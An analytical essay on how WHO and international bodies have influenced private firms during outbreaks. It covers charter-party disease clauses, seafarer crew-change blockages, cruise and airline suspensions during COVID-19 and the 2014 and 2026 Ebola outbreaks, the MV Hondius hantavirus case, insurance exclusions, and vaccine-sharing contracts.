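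BIMCO then made it harder for owners to refuse. Under its *Infectious or Contagious Diseases Clause for Time Charter Parties 2022*, the owner must first take the available precautions, and may refuse only if a high risk to people on board would remain. The owner must also send the charterer written notice with evidence. The charterer still pays for most delays, but not for those that the owner caused or that arise from the ship's earlier voyages. The clause no longer mentions WHO. It keeps the term "reasonable judgement", which a 2011 case on a war-risk clause, *The Triton Lark*, helps to define. The owner must decide in good faith, and the decision must be objectively reasonable. An owner who makes no enquiries risks failing the good-faith test.

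A change in the clause's drafters may explain part of the difference. In 2015 BIMCO thanked one shipowner and four people from shipowners' insurers. The 2022 group also included the mining company Vale and the energy company Eni, which hire ships to move their products.

### The crew-change crisis

During COVID-19, the main difficulty was getting crews off ships. At the peak in September 2020, about 400,000 seafarers had finished their contracts and were waiting to go home, and a similar number were waiting to replace them (IMO, 2021). By March 2021, the number waiting to go home had fallen to about 200,000.

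Closed borders were the main obstacle to crew changes. Each change requires a port that lets seafarers ashore, a country that lets them travel through it, and a flight home. The International Chamber of Shipping's *The COVID-19 pandemic* blamed restrictions by national and local authorities and the suspension of most flights between the main crew-change ports and the countries that supply seafarers, many of them in Asia. IMO had asked governments to designate seafarers as key workers, which would exempt them from some travel restrictions, but fewer than 60 had done so a year into the pandemic. One participant in the interview study *COVID-19 guidelines and its perceived effect on seafarers’ health and wellbeing* said that most matters depended on port authorities and local rules, not company management.

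The problem worsened again in 2021. The Neptune Declaration (2021), an industry initiative on crew changes, reported that the share of seafarers still aboard after their contracts had expired rose from 5.8 percent in its May edition to 9.0 percent in its August edition. The figures came from ten large ship managers with some 90,000 seafarers, according to UNCTAD, the UN trade body. The managers blamed travel restrictions, cancelled flights, lockdowns and stricter port rules, but did not list charterers as a cause.

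Charterers blocked some crew changes that were otherwise possible. In November 2020 INTERCARGO, which represents operators of dry bulk ships, complained that some charterers refused crew changes even when the owner agreed to pay. Maritime Professional's *Charterers Preventing Crew Change Must Be Held Accountable* (2020) reported that charterers treated ships as "toxic" for 14 days after a crew change in certain South-East Asian countries. Some demanded "no crew change" clauses, which kept the ship from diverting to a suitable port while their cargo was on board. IMO reported that in December its head asked charterers to stop demanding these clauses and owners to reject them.

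After that, some charterers seem to have become more discreet. In early 2021, owners and brokers told Lloyd's List that charterers asked when the crew had last changed and then simply hired another ship (*Tensions rise as charterers refuse to fix ships with crew-change commitments*). The mining company BHP denied that it turned ships away because their crews were due to leave. An official of a major charterer admitted anonymously that cargo buyers and sellers were pressing to avoid delays, since "nobody wants to idle time at ports". BIMCO's head of contracts had some sympathy with the charterers, who had delivery dates to meet and had never been contractually obliged to arrange crew changes.

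Much of this evidence comes from owners, who had a financial interest in blaming charterers for the cost. But a research review, *Mental health and wellbeing of seafaring personnel during COVID‐19*, reports that managers and administrators at shipping companies said most owners and charterers had supported diverting ships for crew changes. In March 2021, however, Lloyd's List reported that unions, UN organisations and the shipowners' global association all considered the restrictive clauses widespread in short-term charters. Nobody seems to have counted the seafarers whom charterers alone kept at sea. The delays that charterers feared mostly came from border rules, so charterers probably worsened a crisis that governments had mainly caused.

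### The cruise suspension of March 2020

Cruise lines stopped sailing at almost the same time as the US government ordered them to. In February 2020 more than 700 people caught COVID-19 on the *Diamond Princess*, a ship in quarantine at Yokohama. On 8 March the US State Department advised Americans, especially those with underlying health conditions, not to travel by cruise ship. Viking suspended its cruises on 11 March, and Princess Cruises, which operated the *Diamond Princess*, did so on 12 March. On 13 March the Cruise Lines International Association (CLIA) announced that its members would suspend sailings from US ports for 30 days.

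On 14 March the CDC issued a no-sail order for cruise operators that had not suspended voluntarily, and in April it extended the order to the other large cruise ships in US waters. The companies that suspended voluntarily had done so only a day or so before the order, under heavy government pressure. In June the Cruise Lines International Association (CLIA) extended its members' suspension to 15 September, beyond the CDC order's scheduled expiry in July.

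The order mattered more over time because a voluntary pause costs each company more the longer it lasts, and any one of them could have gained customers by returning early. The order removed that incentive until the end of October 2020, when the CDC replaced it with conditions for a gradual return.

### The MV Hondius, 2026

Unlike the airlines that would not fly to West Africa, a cruise company wanted to bring its ship into port in the spring of 2026, but a government turned it away. Oceanwide Expeditions' MV *Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged expedition ship, left Argentina on 1 April. A passenger fell ill on 6 April and died on 11 April. His wife left the ship at Saint Helena on 24 April and died in Johannesburg two days later. By then other passengers had also gone ashore. The cause was Andes virus, a hantavirus carried by rodents that can occasionally spread between people.

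Oceanwide Expeditions did not know this in April. Its *Press update* (2026) says that nobody on board could determine the cause of the first death. South African tests identified hantavirus in a third patient on 2 May, the day another passenger died on the ship. The British government, rather than the Dutch government or the company, notified WHO that day. The *Hondius* was then approaching Cape Verde, its planned final destination.

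The operator, Oceanwide Expeditions, imposed isolation and hygiene measures on board but could not land anyone without a state's permission. On the evening of 3 May, it was still waiting for Cape Verde to let the sick leave the ship or to help with screening, according to its *m/v Hondius* (2026). Cape Verdean doctors boarded to assess and treat patients. MercoPress (2026) reported that the head of the country's public health institute confirmed the ship could not dock at Praia, and that the health ministry called this a precaution to protect the population.

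The IHR cover this refusal, unlike an airline's decision to drop a route. Under Article 28, a state may not prevent a ship from calling at a port for public health reasons, subject to Article 43's rules on additional measures. If the port is not equipped to apply the necessary health measures, the state may send the ship to the nearest suitable port. Cruise News' *Spain Takes In Hantavirus-Hit Hondius After Cape Verde Ruled Out* (2026) reports that WHO had found Cape Verde unable to manage the disembarkation. If so, the government had good grounds for refusing. If it acted only as a precaution, Article 43 may have required it to justify the refusal to WHO.

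The Dutch government, as the flag state, organised medical evacuation. By 7 May two aircraft had flown three people out of Cape Verde, including two crew members with confirmed infections. But the Dutch government could not open another country's port to the ship. Spain resisted at first, gCaptain reported, but then agreed to receive the ship in the Canary Islands. Tedros thanked the Spanish prime minister for what he called an act of "solidarity" and "moral duty", according to UN Geneva (2026).

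WHO dealt with both governments and the ship. It put an expert on board for the crossing and wrote technical guidance for handling the virus on board. In Cision's *How a little-known virus on a cruise ship*, WHO said it had also informed 12 countries whose nationals had left the ship at Saint Helena. That account credits the notice with the discovery of a case in Zurich. But WHO had reported on 8 May that the Swiss patient isolated himself and contacted local authorities as soon as he fell ill, so the notice may have mattered less than the account suggests.

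The *Hondius* reached Tenerife on 10 May. Local authorities, WHO and several governments led the disembarkation, and non-commercial flights took the passengers home. The ship left the next evening for Rotterdam with 25 crew members and two Dutch health workers. DW reported that local authorities had set up quarantine facilities there for some of the foreign crew. Oceanwide Expeditions wanted to move the ship on in late May but delayed when Rotterdam's health agency advised more cleaning, according to the company's *Press resources regarding m/v Hondius* (2026). Mediafax's *Nava de croazieră unde a izbucnit focarul de hantavirus* reported that the agency cleared the ship on 30 May and that cruises were to resume on 13 June. By 27 May the outbreak had caused 13 cases and three deaths, according to Tedros (Reuters, 2026).

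The Director-General did not declare a PHEIC over the hantavirus. WHO rated the global risk as low and advised against travel or trade restrictions, apart from limits on the movement of high-risk contacts. The response depended on individual governments granting or refusing permission. The company was eager to cooperate because it could not otherwise get its passengers off the ship.

### How insurance changes what other firms do

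An insurer can influence a voyage without forbidding it, by excluding a risk from a policy or making cover conditional. The policyholder must then carry the risk itself, find more expensive cover or avoid the activity. The policyholder's staff, lenders and customers may also insist on insurance, which makes it difficult to go without.

The most relevant insurers for shipowners here are the protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, mutual insurers that cover liabilities to crew, cargo owners and others. An owner may lose some of this cover if a ship departs from the agreed route, so the Standard Club, one of the clubs, recommended BIMCO's disease clause but told owners to check first that it was compatible with their insurance. Maritime Professional's *North P&I Club Advises Inclusion of Ebola-Specific Clauses* (2014) reported that another club had advised its members to add Ebola clauses to their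 charters. These documents show that insurers shaped the contracts that let owners refuse a port, but not that any insurer refused to cover a voyage to West Africa.

The evidence of a restriction is better for the insurer ACE. In October 2014 it confirmed that it was excluding Ebola, case by case, from some liability policies for American organisations with staff or operations in certain African countries. A company with such an exclusion would have had to pay any Ebola claim itself, which gave it a reason to keep people at home. This does not show that any company did so because of the exclusion.

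Travel insurance often depends on government advice. Ordinary British policies usually do not cover trips taken against Foreign Office advice. When the Foreign Office advised against all but essential travel to mainland China on 28 January 2020, people with bookings could often claim for cancelling, while most people who still wanted to go risked travelling uninsured. On 17 March it extended the advice to the whole world. The Foreign Office's advice, rather than WHO's declaration of 30 January, changed the cover. British Airways cited the January advice, not insurance, when it stopped flying to China, so any effect of the policies on that decision is conjecture.

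The same mechanism could work against WHO's aim of keeping flights going. If a government had issued a formal warning in response to the May 2026 request to discourage travel to Ebola areas, travellers could also have lost their insurance cover.

Few foreign health workers will go to an epidemic without some assurance of treatment or evacuation if they fall ill. In October 2014 the Australian government declined to send medical teams to West Africa because it had no arrangement for evacuating them. Britain then promised to look after infected Australian staff as it would its own, which gave them an assurance that commercial insurance had not. In November Australia agreed to fund a private company, Aspen Medical, to run a treatment centre in Sierra Leone.

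A PHEIC declaration can also change insurance cover directly. After COVID-19, London insurers drafted a model exclusion for marine liability policies. Once WHO determines that an outbreak is a PHEIC, the exclusion removes cover for liability for transmitting the disease, unless the policyholder proves that the transmission took place before the determination. Under a policy with this wording, a shipowner would have lost cover for passing on Bundibugyo virus when the PHEIC began on 17 May 2026. It would not have affected the *Hondius*, because WHO did not declare a PHEIC in that case. A declaration meant to mobilise help can therefore make it riskier for shipowners to transport that help, even if WHO advises all governments to keep trade open.

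Event cancellation insurance protects organisers who bought an extension covering pandemics in time. The All England Club had insured the Wimbledon tennis championships against a pandemic since the SARS outbreak of 2003. It cancelled the 2020 tournament on 1 April, and the press reported a payout of more than £100 million. Government restrictions had already made a normal tournament impossible, so the insurance hardly caused the cancellation, but it greatly reduced the financial loss from deciding early. Many organisers had no such extension. Policies that included one typically paid only if the cancellation was necessary and beyond the organiser's control, which gave organisers a reason to wait for a government ban.

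## Would binding governments have changed what firms did?

WHO's advice against stopping traffic was not binding, and many governments stopped it anyway. Binding recommendations might have prevented the flight suspensions, and the decisions already described allow a rough test of this idea. The test assumes that WHO's advice against suspending flights and refusing entry had bound every state in 2014, 2020 and 2026, and that every state had complied. The second assumption is generous, because governments can easily neglect a duty that carries no penalty.

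Of the fifteen stoppages in the table of airlines' decisions, five would probably have gone differently. Kenya could not have ordered Kenya Airways out of Liberia and Sierra Leone, and Senegal could not have disrupted Brussels Airlines' crew changes. KLM's crews would not have faced other countries' entry restrictions. Two cases depend on the rule's wording. The French government only asked Air France to leave Freetown, so the rule would have had to cover requests as well as orders. Uganda's ban on flights to the DRC would have been unlawful only if the advice had clearly applied to affected states, and in May 2026 it did not.

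Nine of the other stoppages were the airlines' own decisions. Airlines can still cancel flights even if their government is barred from suspending them. The table is not a random sample, so the exact proportion means little, but the nine include British Airways in 2014 and all three US carriers in 2020.

The remaining case is Bunia airport, whose closure did the clearest harm to the 2026 response. Boursorama's *Ebola en RDC* (2026) called it the only airport that gave aid organisations access to the centre of the outbreak. It reopened in early June, but only for days. Radio Okapi's *Bunia : les autorités suspendent à nouveau les vols commerciaux face à Ebola* (2026) reported that the government suspended commercial flights again the following weekend and that many travellers found out at the airport. By 23 June, only humanitarian flights and special missions could use it, and local airlines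 were losing money, according to allAfrica's *La suspension des vols à l'aéroport de Bunia* (2026). The headline of ch-aviation's *DR Congo closes Bunia over Ebola outbreak until mid-1Q27* puts the end of the closure in early 2027. A binding version of WHO's advice would hardly have prevented this, since the IHR protect international traffic and a Congolese airline's flight to Bunia from another Congolese city is domestic.

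### The causes that would have remained

Passengers stop booking before governments act. United announced its first cuts to China flights in 2020, citing demand, three days before President Trump signed the US entry ban. During the SARS epidemic of 2003, airlines cancelled 24 percent of Taiwan's international flights between March and May, according to figures that Ferrell and Agarwal cite. Without entry bans, some travellers would have been less afraid of being stranded, so binding governments might have helped demand a little. But airlines can drop routes for reasons unrelated to disease. Turkish Airlines stopped serving Kinshasa on 6 May 2026, nine days before the Congolese government declared the Ebola outbreak, and planned to stay away until late October. The reason was rising operating costs, according to Journal de Kinshasa's *Ebola : Air France suspend ses vols entre Paris et Kinshasa*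 (2026).

Crews have their own reasons to refuse flights. In late May 2026, Air France's unions began talks with management about letting cabin crew withdraw from the Kinshasa route, as TourMaG's *Ebola : des équipages d’Air France interdits d’entrée aux États-Unis* (2026) reported. A month later, a French doctor who had flown home from Kinshasa on 23 June tested positive, the first Ebola diagnosis made in France. Air France cancelled its Kinshasa flights and planned to resume them on 27 June. There is no sign that a government ordered the cancellation, so this is the clearest case in 2026 of an airline choosing to stop flights itself.

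Air France cited the safety of passengers and crew and made its return conditional on stricter health checks at Kinshasa airport. Those checks would probably not have caught the doctor, who had no symptoms when he boarded, according to the French health minister (Soumillon, 2026, *Ebola : Air France suspend ses vols Paris-Kinshasa*). He was therefore unlikely to infect anyone on the flight, though five people who had been near him still had to isolate at home for 21 days. The stricter checks may have reassured crews already worried about the route, and at four flights a week the pause removed only a flight or two in each direction. A French government bound by WHO's advice would have had no obvious ground to object.

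None of the airlines in the table gave liability as its reason, so it is hard to judge how much liability mattered. But it does give airlines an incentive to stop flying, because one that continues may face a claim from a sick employee or passenger, while one that cancels mostly owes refunds and rebooking. WHO's advice could help an airline that kept flying show that it had acted reasonably, as lawyers suggested for shipowners in 2014, but it could do so whether or not the advice bound governments.

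Insurance would have stayed much the same too, because the marine exclusion written after COVID-19 depends on WHO's declaration, not on what governments must do next. Shipowners could still have refused ports under their charters, and charterers could still have avoided ships due for a crew change.

Making recommendations binding on governments would have removed the last cause, the entry rules of third countries, and this would have mattered most in 2026. However, the rules that caused problems for Brussels Airlines and Air France came from the United States, which had left WHO in January. A treaty amendment would not have bound the United States unless it had accepted it.

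### What isolation does to a roster

Such rules can end a route that no one has banned, because they take so many crew members off duty. If an airline flew to an affected country twice a week with a crew of 12 on each flight, and each crew had to isolate for 21 days after returning, six crews, or 72 people, would be unavailable at any time. With four flights a week, as Air France had to Kinshasa, the number would be 144.

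Isolation also adds more to the cost per passenger when demand is weak. Suppose the invented airline pays $200 a day to keep one crew member off duty. Each round trip then costs an extra $50,400 (12 people for 21 days). This adds about $100 per passenger if the aircraft carries 250 people each way, and about $1,000 if it carries 25. The second case is plausible, since Royal Air Maroc's aircraft left Casablanca about 10 percent full in 2014.

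An entry ban is milder than isolation, because a crew that cannot enter the United States can still fly elsewhere. An airline can reserve some crews for the affected route and keep them off its American flights, roughly as Brussels Airlines promised to do. This is easier for an airline with many crews and other destinations.

The American rules for crew became stricter during the year. The arrival restrictions published in the Federal Register (2026) in May governed where flights carrying recent travellers could land, but did not cover crew. By 28 May, an Air France union had learned that the entry ban now covered cabin crew, and the airline was rebuilding its rosters. CDC's *Order* (2026), issued in October, required everyone on a US-bound flight, including crew, to sign a statement that they had not been in the DRC in the previous 21 days. A stop at a Congolese airport counted even for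 people who stayed on the aircraft, so an airline could not avoid the restriction by turning its crew around quickly at Kinshasa.

In the invented example, binding governments to WHO's advice could bring the 72 people back to work if governments had imposed the isolation. All 72 would still stay at home if the airline had agreed to the isolation with its unions.

### Why it is easier to order a firm to stop

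The US do-not-board order of July 2026 shows that a government can directly make airlines refuse passengers. From May, CDC orders had barred many foreign travellers who had recently been in the DRC, Uganda or South Sudan from entering the United States, but not US citizens. On 14 July the CDC announced that Americans leaving the DRC might also be unable to board flights home. The Department of Homeland Security issued this restriction separately from the CDC's entry orders, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CDC order under Title 42 imposes entry restrictions on certain noncitizens* (2026). Americans had to spend 21 days outside the DRC before flying to the United States, unless they got an exception.

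Carriers applied the order at the check-in desk. AILA's *2026 Ebola Traveler Escalation and Resolution Network (TERN) Reference Sheet* (2026), a copy of the government's instructions to carriers posted by a lawyers' association, sets out what staff should do when the system blocks a traveller for unknown reasons. Staff first refresh the booking, because restrictions can change. If the block is due to Ebola, they email the traveller's details to a government team, which should contact the traveller within 24 hours. The sheet includes the question of whether a traveller who has never been to the DRC once booked a trip there and cancelled it, which suggests that a booking alone could trigger a block.

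Foreign airlines applied the rule too. Virgin Atlantic's *Travel Advisory to the USA* (2026) told passengers that the rule also covered US citizens. US Customs and Border Protection warned carriers that it would pursue penalties if they did not comply with its arrival rules. On 28 October American and foreign airlines urged the CDC to reconsider the signed statements (Shepardson, 2026, *Airline groups urge US CDC to reconsider Ebola declaration requirements*). The CDC amended the order that day to make clear that it covered crew, and kept the 3 November start date.

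An order to continue flights is much harder to carry out than an order to refuse a passenger, which only requires the airline to withhold a boarding pass. An airline flying to Kinshasa needs a willing crew, an insured aircraft, landing permission from the Congolese government and money to cover any losses, and its home government controls only some of these. An order to keep flying is also harder to enforce, because an unwilling airline can blame each cancellation on a technical fault or a staff shortage.

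Air-service agreements, under which governments open routes to each other's airlines, normally give a carrier the right to fly a route but no duty to use it. A government could write such a duty into its own airlines' licences, but airlines might then avoid opening routes to countries where they expect outbreaks.

Daniel Jernigan, who led the CDC's response to the West African epidemic, said the do-not-board order would make it harder to recruit American responders, whom the flights were meant to carry, and might encourage travellers to hide where they had been, according to Geo News' *US says Americans returning from Congo must wait 21 days, citing Ebola* (2026). Binding advice against refusing entry might have made a difference here, if it had bound the United States and covered a state's own citizens.

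### What it takes to keep a route open

Governments that want an unprofitable flight usually pay for it. The US Essential Air Service programme pays airlines under contract to serve small communities that might otherwise lose their flights. When a government shutdown threatened the programme, the US Department of Transportation secured another $111 million to keep it going. The programme is domestic and unrelated to outbreaks, but it deals with the same problem of too few passengers.

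A government can also make flying a condition of financial aid to airlines. In 2020 the US CARES Act allowed the Department of Transportation to require airlines that accepted federal aid to keep serving places they had served before March. This requirement concerned service within the United States.

Governments can use indemnities to cover risks that insurers won't. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers cancelled much of the airlines' cover for third-party damage from war and terrorism. The US and British governments, among others, then provided cover so that aircraft could keep flying. No comparable indemnity is known for airlines serving an Ebola-affected country.

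Contracts signed in advance can secure aircraft, but not necessarily for the most dangerous leg. US airlines commit aircraft to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet in return for access to government business. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 of these aircraft for the evacuation from Afghanistan. The airliners carried people onward from bases elsewhere, while military aircraft flew into Kabul.

Charters and UN flights did much of this work in the 2026 outbreak. Logupdate Africa's *How humanitarian logistics is supporting DRC's Ebola response* (2026) reports that the Kenyan cargo airline Astral Aviation flew more than 150 tonnes of supplies on 13 charter flights. It used Boeing 747s from Liège to Nairobi and smaller 737s from there to Bunia. Kenya Airways Cargo carried about 75 tonnes, 40 of them on charters to Juba in South Sudan. The UN Humanitarian Air Service flew supplies between Entebbe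 and Bunia as part of an operation by aid agencies that moved more than 1,000 tonnes by air and road.

These flights replaced cargo capacity better than they replaced ordinary passenger services. A charter needs a customer with enough cargo or people to fill it, so it is little use to a single nurse or laboratory technician. Flights also could not solve the problem of travel beyond the airport. In November, fighting blocked roads around Bunia, and about a dozen people, including two WHO staff, were trapped for three days in a hospital to the north-east, according to Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026), in *Fighting in Eastern DR Congo Forces Ebola Workers to Evacuate*.

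Ferrell and Agarwal propose that WHO arrange the payment in advance through an auction in which airlines bid to serve affected areas. The scheme would also offer incentives to staff. They wrongly believe that a PHEIC already obliges states to follow WHO's travel advice, but their proposal is directed at airlines. It would address lost revenue and some of the crews' reluctance, but it would still depend on third countries letting those crews in, so it would work better alongside binding rules for governments.

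### Reasons to leave the decision with airlines

Airlines have safety duties of their own, and they cannot judge from a general recommendation whether a particular flight is safe. An airline may know, for example, that its crew hotel cannot isolate a sick steward, or that it has no way to evacuate one. In June 2026 the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) rated the risk of catching Bundibugyo virus on a commercial flight as very low and repeated the advice against suspending flights. EASA's *Ebola Virus Disease (EVD)* (2026) nevertheless recommended that airlines flying to affected areas update their own risk assessments. Similarly, the *Guidance Note on Ebola Disease (Bundibugyo Virus)* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association, encouraged airlines to keep flying, "consistent with their safety assessments and applicable government guidance".

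This argument works better for some suspensions than for others. British Airways had to consider the health services its crews might need in Freetown and Monrovia. Korean Air stopped flying to Nairobi when Kenya had no cases, so it is harder to see what its safety assessment could have contained.

WHO's advice can also come late. Four airlines had stopped flying to some of the affected countries before WHO declared the 2014 emergency and issued its recommendations, so making those recommendations binding could not have prevented the airlines' decisions.

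WHO can also be wrong. Its advice to keep flights going is sound for Ebola, which people spread only once they are ill. The case for that advice was much weaker for COVID-19 in January 2020, because people could spread the virus before they felt ill. If the advice had been binding then, governments that suspected this would have had to keep their borders open until WHO changed it, unless the treaty let them depart from it based on their own evidence, roughly as Article 43 already does.

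## How have international bodies reached private firms?

Governments controlled only some of the reasons airlines stopped flying, so WHO and other international bodies have also tried to influence companies themselves. In outbreaks, they have mostly appealed to companies through trade associations. In other fields, international bodies have signed contracts with companies or relied on national laws that many countries base on a common standard. Nuclear power plant operators have also agreed to inspect one another.

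### Appeals through trade associations

On 18 August 2014, ten days after it declared the West African Ebola epidemic an international emergency, WHO formed a Travel and Transport Task Force with organisations closer to those industries. *Travel and Transport in Relation to Ebola Virus Disease (EVD) Outbreak*, a page from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists among them the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the airline association IATA. Maritime Professional's *IMO Joins International Ebola Task Force* (2014) reports that the shipping agency IMO and associations of shipowners and cruise lines had joined by 4 September. The Task Force had no power over any company, but an airline might listen to its own association more readily than to a health agency. IATA's 240 members carried 84 percent of the world's air traffic.

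IATA appealed to airlines the same day. Bhuckory (2014), in *IATA asks airlines to halt isolation of Ebola-hit nations*, reported that IATA cited WHO's view that travel bans were unnecessary and the risk of infection on flights was low. Airlines needed only to screen passengers at airports in the affected areas, isolate anyone who might be ill and disinfect the aircraft afterwards. Raphael Kuuchi, IATA's vice president for Africa, acknowledged that some airlines might have stopped flying there because demand had fallen. Reassurance about infection was unlikely to restore that demand quickly.

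More airlines withdrew anyway. Air France had just said it was maintaining its flights to Sierra Leone and Guinea, but nine days later it stopped flying to Freetown at the French government's request.

The heads of WHO and ICAO also wrote to health and aviation ministers. Their joint letter of 29 August, ICAO's *Public Health Emergency* (2014), said that people were dying unnecessarily because health workers could not reach the affected countries. They objected to flight restrictions, slow clearances and even limits on overflights. They did not write to airlines, perhaps because ICAO's members are states.

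The letter had limited success. In slides from that autumn, ICAO listed 15 states that had published restrictions on flights or passengers, including Kenya, Senegal and Cameroon, and admitted that countries were not implementing its and WHO's recommendations. It attributed the restrictions to health authorities and heads of government, whom an aviation agency has little power to overrule. ICAO also reported that it had helped persuade some states to lift their restrictions, but it did not name any airline that had resumed flights.

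On 10 November the Task Force called on both governments and the transport industry to follow WHO's recommendations, in a statement that TravelDailyNews published in full. The Task Force was still planning to collect data on restrictions and work with authorities to reduce them. UNWTO (2014), the UN tourism organisation's page on the statement, also records the Task Force's concern that ill seafarers could not get medical care if their ships had called at ports in the region.

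No airline is known to have resumed a route because of these appeals. The appeals may have encouraged airlines that were already willing to fly. Brussels Airlines, for example, consulted WHO while keeping to its normal timetable in August. But Brussels Airlines and Royal Air Maroc both had other reasons to keep flying, and might have done so without WHO's advice.

ICAO responded faster in 2026, issuing *Ebola Virus Disease (Bundibugyo)* (2026) three days after WHO's declaration, compared with three weeks for its 2014 letter. On 26 May it urged governments and "aviation stakeholders" to adhere strictly to WHO's recommendations, as ATC News' *International air services remain safe amid Ebola outbreak* (2026) reported. UN News' *International Airlines Urged to Stick to Safety Measures* (2026) took this to include flight operators. ICAO's summary of WHO's advice still asked governments to keep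 airlines from going beyond it, although WHO had omitted that request from its formal recommendations four days earlier.

KLM cancelled its Entebbe flights three days after ICAO's appeal. To prevent this, ICAO would have had to persuade the countries whose entry rules affected KLM's crews, not KLM itself. Brussels Airlines kept flying, but Parodi dates its announcement to the week before KLM's, so it had apparently decided before the appeal.

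WHO's technical note of 26 May gave airlines practical guidance on training staff, managing a suspected case, tracing contacts and cleaning aircraft. An airline that knows how to deal with a sick passenger has one less reason to stop flying, though the note could not make half-empty flights profitable.

UN bodies had addressed companies more directly during the crew-change crisis. In May 2021, five months after the IMO head's appeal to charterers, IMO, the UN human rights office and two other UN bodies published a checklist to help companies that hire ships or own the cargo avoid keeping seafarers on board too long. They based it on the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which a company should avoid contributing to abuses even if no law requires it to.

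Some charterers, including Cargill and Rio Tinto, responded by signing the Neptune Declaration in January 2021. But the complaints about restrictive clauses continued that spring, and there seem to be no figures on whether charterers changed their behaviour.

### When airlines want governments to follow WHO

IATA has also cited WHO's advice when governments imposed rules that airlines disliked. In a guidance note of 29 October 2014, IATA (2014) urged governments to follow WHO and avoid a patchwork of national measures. It said that public health measures were the responsibility of states, "not airlines". In the note, IATA relayed WHO's encouragement to airlines to keep routes open but made no such request itself.

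The note also opposed new demands from some governments that airlines search their bookings for people who had been in West Africa. IATA replied that a traveller could fly from West Africa to a European hub on one ticket and continue on another, so the second airline's records would show a journey that began in Europe. This technical objection was sound, but IATA also had an interest in making it, because the searches would have cost its members money.

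During COVID-19, IATA again urged states to comply with WHO's recommendations. Aviation.Travel's *IATA welcomes WHO Emergency Committee risk management recommendations* reported that IATA opposed making vaccination a condition of entry and wanted governments to pay for the tests they required. A test cost about $100 or more, and some journeys needed several. IATA also supported early vaccination for aircrew. WHO's advice on each of these points would have helped airlines sell tickets or keep crews at work.

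A trade association is therefore useful to WHO when following its advice saves members money, but the association can only ask them to comply when the advice would cost them money, as on the routes to West Africa in 2014.

### What the reviews after the 2014 epidemic proposed

The official reviews concentrated on governments. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which WHO's Director-General set up at the request of its executive board, found that nearly a quarter of WHO's member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not called for. It wanted disincentives for such measures. In early 2016, a UN panel under Jakaya Kikwete, a former president of Tanzania, went a little further by proposing mechanisms to deal quickly with breaches of WHO's temporary recommendations by states "and others", which could include airlines.

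The clearest proposal about companies came from outside the UN system, from an independent panel of academics and health experts in 2015. The panel wanted WHO to confront governments that restricted travel without scientific justification. It also wanted WHO to develop frameworks for cooperation with whole industries, so that airlines and shipping companies would keep providing crucial services in an emergency. The appeals of 2014 did not settle where crews would stay or who would evacuate them if they fell ill, and such a framework could have done so in advance.

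WHO (2015) referred the interim panel's proposals on the Regulations to a review committee. The committee reported in 2016 and mainly blamed states for failing to implement the Regulations, rather than the text. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) had made a similar criticism, adding that WHO had not used the authority it already had. Both criticisms suggest a need for stricter enforcement against governments, which would not have affected an airline that chose to stop flying a route.

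No industry-wide framework of the proposed kind seems to exist. ICAO has created protocols through which states, airlines, airports and health agencies share information, and the international standards on air travel now have a chapter on health. Neither the protocols nor the chapter commits an airline to keep a route open. In 2019 and again in 2026, WHO asked governments to work with airlines, which is roughly the same approach as before the reviews.

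### Contracts with vaccine manufacturers

WHO has more influence over makers of influenza vaccines because it coordinates a network of laboratories that collects the viruses they need from around the world. In 2011 governments adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework, under which a company that receives potentially pandemic viruses from the network must sign a contract with WHO. WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* explains that each shipment comes with a notice of this requirement and that a public online system records where the viruses go.

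A vaccine or antiviral manufacturer must choose at least two of six commitments. It can donate at least 10 percent of its pandemic vaccine to WHO or reserve at least 10 percent for WHO at an affordable price. Under the model contract, WHO can negotiate these shares within a range of 5 to 20 percent. The other options cover antiviral drugs and licences for other manufacturers. As a rule, a company may pass the virus on only to a recipient that has also signed a contract.

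The percentages apply to production in real time, which matters because rich countries order early. Suppose a manufacturer makes 50 million doses a month and has promised to donate 10 percent. It owes WHO 5 million doses each month from the start, even if governments have already ordered its entire output.

If a manufacturer does not deliver, WHO can take the dispute to binding arbitration. But the model contract leaves liability, termination and the governing law to negotiation, so a breach could cost a manufacturer much more under one contract than under another.

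WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports more than 100 signed contracts, which cover about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production. Most are with research institutions. A breakdown that seems slightly older lists 76 contracts with universities and other research institutions, 15 with vaccine and antiviral manufacturers and two with diagnostics companies. Research institutions do not have to promise anything in return, though 29 offered to contribute, mostly through training.

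WHO's contracts with manufacturers are meant to get the slow process of negotiation done before an emergency begins. WHO reviews them at least every four years to keep them ready for use. Nobody knows whether the manufacturers would deliver, because there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011. The contracts did not apply to COVID-19 because it is caused by a coronavirus, not an influenza virus.

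Governments can still prevent a willing company from keeping its promise. During COVID-19, the Serum Institute of India had agreed to supply COVAX, the vaccine-sharing programme that WHO helped run. India held back exports in March 2021, when its own cases were rising sharply, and deliveries to COVAX did not resume until November. A contract with WHO does not override an export ban, so WHO also needs the cooperation of the manufacturer's home government.

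### The unfinished pathogen-sharing annex

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025, would extend this model beyond influenza. Under Article 12, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts to give WHO rapid access to their vaccines, drugs and tests in a pandemic emergency, with a target of 20 percent of production. They would donate at least 10 percent of production and reserve the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. But governments left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt that annex.

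Genetic data make firms harder to reach than under the influenza scheme, because a company can now design a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence without receiving a sample. Chinese scientists put the genome of the COVID-19 virus in a public database in January 2020, and vaccine developers started work from it. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) quotes David Reddy, head of the international association of pharmaceutical manufacturers, as saying this open sharing "worked incredibly well". Many lower-income countries, however, remember that richer countries got the vaccines first.

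Some governments would therefore keep the data in a closed database, open only to registered users who have signed contracts with WHO. The African Group has proposed that countries or regions keep control of the data. UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post* reports that, under this plan, a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional hub for access and another with WHO on sharing the benefits. Either scheme would give WHO leverage, but each extra contract could delay a scientist who needs the sequence at once. A single public copy of the sequence would also weaken that leverage.

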